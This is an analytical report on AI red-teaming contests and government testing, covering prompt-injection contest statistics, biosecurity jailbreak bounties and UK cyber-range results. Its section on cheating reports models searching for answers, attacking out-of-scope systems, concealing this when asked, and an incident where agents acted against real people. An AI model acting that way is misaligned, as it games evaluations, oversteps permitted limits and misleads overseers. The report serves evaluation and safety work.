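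This contest covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. This differs from misuse because an outsider turns the agent against its user. To score, a contestant had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, usually, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

| | 2025 challenge | Late 2025 contest |
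|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 days | three weeks |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Harmful behaviours | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | about 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Success rate, strongest to weakest model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives rounder numbers for the later contest, with over 400 participants and more than 250,000 attempts, and reports that contestants succeeded at least once against every model. The overall success rates of the two contests are almost equal, at 3.4% and 3.2%. But the later contest used newer models and different tasks, most of which also required concealment, so the similar rates are not evidence that safeguards had stayed the same.

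Judging was harder than in a contest to crash software. A program could check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, but in most scenarios an automated judge also had to score the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. A reply passed if it scored above 7 on each. The organisers chose that threshold based on their experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have produced somewhat different success rates.

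Both contests support the view that a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards vary separately. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a weak correlation of −0.31 that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models were also harder to break. A government could not tell from the contest rankings alone which model knew the most science, let alone which could do the most damage.

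### "At least one success" and "success rate"

A headline that every model failed at least once sounds alarming, and a success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring. Both are true of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the later contest. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 0.5% | If *p* = 8.5% |
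|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. At that volume, a model would need a success rate far below 0.5% to have a realistic chance of resisting every attempt. Whether a model was broken at least once therefore depends heavily on how long people kept trying. That measure matters when an attacker can practise in private and needs to succeed only once. The success rate is more useful for comparing models that faced the same crowd, or for deciding how much protection to add around an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day.

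Real attempts are not independent, as a third measure from Dziemian and colleagues shows. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 of the 37 behaviours in the main part of the contest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37. If every attempt on Claude had had a 0.5% chance of success, and contestants had spread their attempts evenly across the behaviours, they would have broken about 30. Evidently, either Claude was weaker on a few behaviours or contestants concentrated their attempts on those. Someone who plans to use the model would want to know which 13 behaviours were broken, and neither headline figure shows this.

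The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could read a model's response and submit it for judgment only if it seemed promising, and they submitted 67,634. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. The rate would also fall if many contestants were beginners, or rise if one contestant reused a good attack many times, even if the models stayed the same.

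Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually have to guess at both, so their attacks probably succeed less often, but this does not establish a limit on what a skilled attacker could achieve. Contestants had three weeks, a modest prize pool and only one turn, so an attacker who could adapt to the agent's replies over several turns might do better. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. When the researchers later reran a selection of successful attacks, Kimi K2 was somewhat more robust with reasoning on.

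Those reruns show why the strongest model is the most valuable to attack. Forty-four attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of the attacks taken from the Qwen model worked on Claude. If contestants focus on easy targets, the organisers may collect thousands of successes that reveal almost nothing about the best-protected model. The organisers partly guarded against this by giving each contestant the models under random names, and most models drew a similar number of attackers.

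### The relaunch and the private contests

Gray Swan repeated the prompt-injection contest through 2026, with rounds in the first quarter, April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. In October it relaunched the Arena with its largest prize pool yet. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the new challenge offered $300,000, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection funded it. The targets were agents in the harnesses that customers use, so the results should be easier to apply to products than results from a simulated shop or clinic.

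More money became necessary, or at least useful, because the work got harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest clever red teamers could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes far more technical skill, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but only because Gray Swan has worked to keep them interested. The company now offers beginners' exercises and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice.

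A shrinking pool of skilled attackers makes low success rates harder to interpret. If attacks on next year's models succeed half as often, the safeguards may have improved, or the best attackers may have found other work. A sponsor could tell which by including an old model in every contest as a fixed target. If the success rate against that model also fell, the attackers had probably become less skilled as a group.

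All models on the public Arena have their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes with models that have no safeguards, and admits only vetted people who have signed nondisclosure agreements. These contests could measure ability directly, but they also carry more risk while they are running. Fredrikson said the company first tests whether anyone can escape its simulated environments, then watches for signs that an agent has found an unknown flaw and broken out. The Arena's rules require a person to direct each AI agent and bar contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

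Private contests lose much of what makes a contest attractive. A lawyer with no record in the field might never have passed the vetting, and outsiders cannot check the results because nobody is allowed to discuss them.

### Why biology needs a different design

Entrants in a hacking contest can prove the real skill with a harmless token, such as the secret value that DARPA's machines could read from a program's memory in 2016. Biology has no such token, because the convincing proof that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would be the pathogen itself, or instructions that experts believed would work. An open contest would invite strangers to produce those instructions and pay most for the best ones. The organisers could not test an entry without doing the dangerous experiment, and they could not fix what it revealed the way a software company fixes a flaw.

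OpenAI's bounties avoid the problem by testing the safeguard. In the first, which opened in July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to whoever first found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of a set of questions on biological and chemical safety from a new conversation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. People had to apply or be invited, and they signed a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found. When OpenAI (2025) repeated the offer that August, the jailbreak also had to avoid triggering the company's moderation.

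OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April 2026, cut the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The new reward applied at first to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but OpenAI planned to end testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July and to add later models. Entrants must still apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

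This is the closest existing scheme to the threshold bounty that Rethink Priorities proposed in 2023. Because the questions are fixed, OpenAI can check a claim quickly. It can also choose questions it already has answers to, so a winning entry need not create new dangerous knowledge. But the threshold tests the safeguards. A winning entry would show that one prompt could get the model to answer several forbidden questions, which is worth knowing because such a prompt can spread to people with no skill of their own. It would not show whether the answers would bring a novice closer to a weapon.

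If nobody wins, the safeguards may be strong, or the prize may be too small to attract the few people who have both the biological knowledge and the skill at jailbreaking. OpenAI may have doubled the reward to rule out the second explanation, but the only reason it gave was to strengthen its safeguards. Because of the nondisclosure agreement, outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI to tell them whether anyone has won.

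### Proxy tasks and trials by experts

To measure a model's biological ability, testers use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills as harmful ones, and they test versions of the model that don't refuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this with OpenAI's latest flagship model before its release in November 2026. Its testers received several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards, one with only the outer filters switched off, and others with the full protection customers get.

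SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on a test of practical virology questions, against 21.6% for human experts. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's ability rather than the help an ordinary user could get. The difference between the two was larger in a simulated attempt to evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, where the version without safeguards scored 69.8% and the fully protected versions refused every request. A contest on the protected versions could have ended with no successes even though the underlying model had the ability.

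SecureBio also found a fault that such a contest might have missed. With the outer filters off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests in the DNA test, where earlier models had refused all of them. The refusals trained into the model should have been a second line of defence, but they had almost vanished. Customers would not have noticed, because the outer filters still blocked every such request. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A jailbreaker would also have exposed the fault, but only after getting past the filters, which is harder. SecureBio needed access that no public contestant has, and it delivered preliminary findings in four days.

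A good score on a proxy task is hard to translate into a level of danger. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results. The work would have taken weeks in a real laboratory, and the model got no human guidance once a run had started. OpenAI added that it did not yet have a threshold for worrying help.

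In principle, a government could turn tasks like these into an open contest. But the closer a proxy is to the harmful task, the more useful the winning method is to someone who wants to do harm. SecureBio saw this problem on a small scale when, in some runs, the model replaced a dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. The testers noted that its help could still apply to dangerous sequences.

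For questions with no safe proxy, OpenAI ran a very small trial. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, in a secure setting, to see whether it would come up with new biological threats. The details stayed within the testing group. The experts judged the model weak at combining known ideas into new threats. They were told to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might at first, so their verdict applies to that kind of attacker and is poor evidence of what an expert could get from the model with a month of sustained effort.

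The US government has also worked on fixed tests. CAISI, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), partnered with the company Scale on DualChem, a set of tasks meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as the partnership's first benchmark.

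### The hackathons in the US Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a government hackathon in which leading American academics would test AI systems, according to the American Institute of Physics. Under the plan, the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Science Foundation would help coordinate it.

There is no public sign that the hackathon took place by December 2026. In January the House Science Committee listed steps that agencies had taken since the plan came out. The list included up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories and a Presidential AI Challenge for students and teachers, but no testing hackathon. Agencies may have held one without publicity, though that seems unlikely if they wanted to attract academics.

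The nearest substitute is AI Forge, a programme that the National Science Foundation announced with DARPA in 2026, in collaboration with CAISI. It covers some of the same topics, including how well AI systems withstand deliberate attack, and it also seeks talent from universities. But it selects and funds research projects, so it won't produce many competing attempts on one model.

British government departments held AI hackathons with a different aim. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, reported in June that departments had used the events to try out frontier models and had found and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities. The count measures useful repair work, but as with DARPA's bounty on real software, there is no known total number of vulnerabilities to compare it with.

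## Government testing without a contest

Britain's AI Security Institute helped sponsor Gray Swan's contests, but it also looks for dangerous capabilities itself, without prizes or outside entrants. The British government set it up in 2023, and the institute reports that it studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years. Developers share their models with it under voluntary agreements, according to Shepparton News, and some let it test a model before release with the safeguards switched off.

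The institute has no legal powers, so it can test only what developers give it. In the spring of 2026, its researchers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

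### The elicitation protocol

In mid-2025, one of the institute's teams spent two months standardising how its researchers run elicitation experiments. Existing methods were inconsistent, and a method that worked on one model or task often failed on another.

The UK AISI protocol is a checklist. Researchers set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, in which material from the scoring tasks is used to tune the method. They then look for gross failures and fix them. This step should have caught the harness in Palisade's second contest that could not work with outside machines. Researchers also check that the model is using its tools properly, work through the prompting techniques that might help, and report methods that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them.

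The protocol links elicitation to the attackers a government worries about, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing budget. A model might be dangerous in the hands of a well-funded group that can run many agents at once but of little use to an amateur with a chat window, so a single score cannot describe both cases.

Researchers cannot know from a checklist when they have tried everything. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms and leaves them to a working group.

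### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The institute's most realistic hacking tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent can attempt a multi-step attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with four sections and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder. Another range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network. The institute acknowledges that these ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert.

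| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
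| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Counting steps gave the institute some warning before any model finished. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports an average of 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. If the institute had recorded only complete attacks, the older model would have scored zero, just as recording only whether Stanley finished would have hidden most of its progress.

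AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results and concludes that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change an estimate. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself, because if the two versions were equally good, a gain at least that large would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. Cooling Tower strengthens the case, because no model had completed it before. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview had both got stuck on its ordinary office computers before reaching the control system.

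The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range took five months to design, build and secure. The designers had planted a weak route for the model to find in the earlier ranges, but they planted none in Zero Energy.

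AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy in every run that finished, with their cyber safeguards disabled and no human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best results on The Last Ones in July, failed every time, though the institute thinks that more time, more tokens or a different prompt might have changed that. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 are from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

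The models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. The institute had not seen models work this way in its ranges before. The range was meant to stay difficult for some time, but the two strongest models now differ on it only in speed and cost.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's weaknesses. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can move through a well-built network, but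 poor evidence that they can get into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is correct for the task the models faced, but the setup error made that task easier than the one the institute designed.

### Paying for a higher estimate

An in-house team can raise its estimate of a model's ability by letting the model work longer. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, each gave models released up to November 2025 much larger budgets than testers normally allow. The institute raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work, so they could keep track of a long attempt.

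Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, which is consistent with what McFadyen and colleagues found. On the cyber ranges, the institute allowed 100 million tokens, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

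Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens).

The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. The institute's runs cost around $10 on average at the 50-million limit, so such an attempt might cost roughly $500. A government could easily afford one, but it needs to test many tasks, with several attempts at each.

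Many short attempts can be a better use of money than a few long ones. Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In the illustration, the 2-million-token attempts use 40 million tokens per success, against 167 million for the 50-million-token attempts. Twenty-five short attempts would use as many tokens as one long attempt, and if each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. But the 5% might instead mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, in which case repeating short attempts would gain nothing. Testers have to look at the results for each task to know which is true.

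The institute sometimes keeps the token budget low on purpose. It allows only 2.5 million tokens when it estimates models' time horizons to track progress over time. It estimates these horizons as Palisade did, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

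The cap makes models comparable, but AISI says it understates what they can do. Even so, the test was becoming too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the cap, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. Officials can use the capped figure to track how fast models are improving, but they need the result from the largest budget to judge how dangerous a model is.

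Spending more on tokens also shows only what a model can do with the methods the team already has. If the team has overlooked a better harness, more tokens won't help them find it.

### Models that cheat

A low score can understate a model's ability, but a success should be solid evidence of it unless the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. Hacking tests need clear limits, because the model is supposed to break into the designated target but nothing else.

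All five models in the July 2026 study tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. The institute thinks the details of training matter more.

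A language model checked the records of the runs for cheating. The researchers tested it against cases they had found by hand, but it may have missed some cheating, so the rates are lower bounds. The rates count all attempts to cheat, many of which failed, so they do not mean that a tenth of the institute's reported successes were false.

When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

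People therefore still have to read the records. The institute reviews them by hand for every capability result it publishes, and it knows of no cheating that has inflated those results. Manual review gives reasonable assurance for now, but it is slow, and a more capable model might hide cheating better. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, has built a tool to search its past records for cheating. METR found that cheating had badly compromised its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

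On 28 July, a week after the cheating study came out, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its own test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the permitted scope and took actions directed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases were near misses.

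The test conditions contributed to this behavior. The institute had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters to see the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. These conditions do not fully explain the behavior, since agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

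Zero Energy ran with the internet switched off. A real attacker can download tools and look things up, so this precaution may have made the models look weaker than they are.

### Bringing in outsiders

The institute has also paid outsiders for ideas while doing the testing itself. In November 2024 it opened a bounty for new tests of whether AI agents can do risky things on their own, and for harnesses that would improve an agent's performance. Applicants first submitted a design. Those proposing tests who passed this stage received £2,000 for computing, and the institute expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for each successful task, or £100 to £200 per hour of development. It extended the deadline by two weeks because of high interest.

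This scheme falls between a contest and a contract. Anyone could apply, but staff chose whose work to develop, gave feedback along the way, and based payment partly on the hours a task needed. An outsider could contribute a better harness without access to an unreleased model. But without that access, outsiders could not keep adjusting their methods to a particular new model, which is a large part of the skill in elicitation.

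Specialist companies have closer access to the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests the company ran with OpenAI. In one, called FrontierCyber, models try to achieve set goals by attacking current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In the process, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let it run its own code on the server. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the affected products and has withheld the details.

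The company sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be, and those predictions worked poorly for AI.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and apart from the elite level, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the easy ones. A threshold such as "solves hard challenges" would therefore mean less than it seems to. The zero scores at the elite level are more informative, though they are null results from one team.

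Comparisons over time also need care. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the same model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%, compared with 15% in the later report, but the set of challenges had changed in between. Irregular accounted for this by comparing the two models on the same version of the test.

Irregular and the institute seem to disagree about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The institute thinks its own results support OpenAI's view that the model has reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only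 a high-level goal. Irregular's elite challenges bear mainly on the first ability and Zero Energy on the second, so Irregular and the institute could both be right. But their conclusions depend heavily on what counts as "hardened", and Zero Energy had no defenders on duty.

### Hacking ability at the end of 2026

Until April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. By November, the best models were getting through a much better defended network every time and finding unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI reported that one of them, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench.

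The models' ability to evade detection is less certain. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's tests of this ability and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so the large gains elsewhere did not extend to stealth. These results matter because the institute could not tell from its ranges whether a security team would notice an attack in time to stop it.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC did consider it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards, though it expected such attacks to be detectable.

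Actual attackers were using weaker tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The attackers relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

That gap may not last. In July, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects abilities like those of the Astra models to reach open models during 2027. Once they do, users will be able to switch off safeguards without a developer's cooperation, and tests without safeguards will measure abilities that ordinary users have access to.

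### Testing in the United States

The American government has set up testing of its own, and less of it is public. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a platform called AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. If developers have never seen the data, a model cannot have memorised the answers, which removes one source of inflated scores but does not address weak elicitation.

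The voluntary framework for testing hacking ability came a week later. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered it on 2 June and that officials finished it by the deadline. The tests are meant to happen before a model is released. When the White House announced that the framework was complete, talks about the next steps were still under way and the metrics were not yet public.

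Some American results are public. In July CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. There is also good reason to keep the tasks secret, since developers could train their models on published ones. But the British institute keeps many of its tasks private and still publishes its token limits, numbers of runs and mistakes. Without that information about the American tests, outsiders who hear that a model fell below some level of danger can't tell whether it lacked the ability or the testers stopped too soon.

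## Whether contests find capabilities that in-house tests miss

The best-known evidence that in-house tests miss capabilities comes from two sets of hacking tests whose first published scores were far too low. Another team soon got the models to score much higher on each set, but neither of these later teams was competing for a prize.

### Low scores that later teams raised

In April 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Some of the tests gave a model a program of about 100 lines and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) reported that no model did very well and that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence against it.

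Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, published much higher scores. Meta had told models to give only the answer, so they could not reason in writing, run the program or correct a near miss. Google's harness, Project Naptime, let a model browse the code, run scripts and examine the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. It also checked answers automatically, so a model could make many separate attempts and succeed if any one of them was correct.

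In Google's headline results, scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and from 24% to 76% on more advanced memory flaws. The detailed results for one model, GPT-4 Turbo, show where the gains came from. The scores are averages that include partial credit.

| Tests | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
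|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory flaws | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, without an easy shortcut | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

The buffer overflow result holds up well. Single tries with Naptime's tools averaged 71%, while even 20 tries with Meta's prompt produced only partial solutions.

The other headline figure exaggerates the effect of the harness. Meta had put GPT-4 Turbo's score at 16%, not 24%. Glazunov and Brand doubled that 16% to 32% just by adding a tool that detects memory errors more reliably. They also found that some of the test programs had an unintended, easily triggered flaw. When they removed it and gave each method 20 tries, Naptime raised the score from 32% to 55%.

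Google's own elicitation was also incomplete. Like Meta's prompt, Naptime's did not state that the models had to exploit a vulnerability. When the researchers added a sentence stating this, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

The other case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Palisade's report on its two contests, Petrov and Volkov (2025) say that an early test put GPT-4o at up to 40% and that Palisade reached 92% in five weeks. But the 40% was the score of an older model, GPT-4, on all 100 puzzles. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, the original account of Palisade's work, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) dropped 15 puzzles, mostly because they needed unavailable internet resources. On the remaining 85, GPT-4o solved 26 in one attempt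 and 43 in ten with the basic harness, and 79 in five attempts with the improved harness. The published comparison mixes two models and two sets of puzzles, but comparing GPT-4o's results on the same 85 puzzles shows a gain of about the same size.

Palisade's improvements were ordinary ones, such as installing more tools, allowing more steps and letting the agent see its full history. The largest gain came from ReAct, a published technique in which the model writes down its reasoning before each command. Removing any one of the other harness changes lowered the score by at most eight puzzles. The benchmark's creators already knew about ReAct. *InterCode* (2023) includes an example in which ReAct correctly answers a database question that a simpler strategy got wrong.

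Some of the puzzles may have been in the models' training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it still got nine right, although seven of those looked easy. Exposure in training is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because GPT-4o had the same training when it solved only 43.

Petrov and Volkov suggest that later teams score higher because knowledge of how to use a model builds up, because they put in more effort, or because they are lucky. Only luck would be a direct reason to have many teams. If the reason is accumulated knowledge, a government can have the same team test the model again six months later, and if the reason is effort, it can give that team a larger budget.

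The low scores also came from weak baselines. Meta used default settings and described its results as a demonstration of the tests, not a comprehensive evaluation. Teams that look for dangerous capabilities now try harder. UK AISI's checklist covers tools and prompting techniques, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use further training, multiple agents and whatever tools help most. The review gave that developer 75% for matching the effort of likely attackers, with a request for more detail on the attackers' assumed resources. The 2024 gains therefore probably overstate what outsiders would add to a careful in-house test today.

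Careful teams can still miss things. Palisade had already published its InterCode-CTF results when it entered Cyber Apocalypse, yet its harness could not work with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the puzzles required. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities after a system is in use, when far more people are experimenting with it than any testing team could employ.

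### How much several teams add

Suppose a model can do something dangerous, but only with the right method, and each team has a chance *p* of finding that method. If *n* teams work independently, the formula for repeated attacks on a model's safeguards also gives the chance that at least one team finds it:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance for each team | 1 team | 7 teams | 20 teams | 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
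| 1% | 1% | 7% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each team independently has a 20% chance of finding a method that reveals a dangerous capability, there is a 79% chance that at least one of seven teams will find it. Both of DARPA's hacking contests had seven finalists. Having seven teams helps much less when the method is very hard to find. If each team has a 1% chance, all seven will miss it 93% of the time.

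The in-house team may be more likely than an outside team to find the method because it has better access to the model. If its chance were 80%, it would do about as well alone as seven outside teams with a 20% chance each. A contest would then be a poor replacement for the in-house team, but it could still be a good addition. The in-house team alone would miss the method 20% of the time, while the chance of all eight teams missing it would be only about 4%.

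These figures assume that one team's failure says nothing about another's, which is rarely true. Teams that use the same model, read the same papers and install the same tools will tend to fail together. As a simple illustration, let *s* be the chance that all the teams depend on the same approach, so that they succeed or fail as one. The chance of at least one success becomes

*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*].

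If *p* is 20%, *s* is one half and there are seven teams, the result is about 50% instead of 79%. If the teams always share an approach, it falls to 20%, the same as with one team.

The AI Cyber Challenge shows how much teams can overlap in the flaws they miss. Zhang and colleagues report that all seven finalists used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and ran fuzzers in parallel. They also report that each team submitted between one and 43 accepted proofs. If the teams had missed flaws independently at the rates those numbers imply, the expected number of flaws missed by all seven would have been less than one of the 63 planted, but the actual number was nine.

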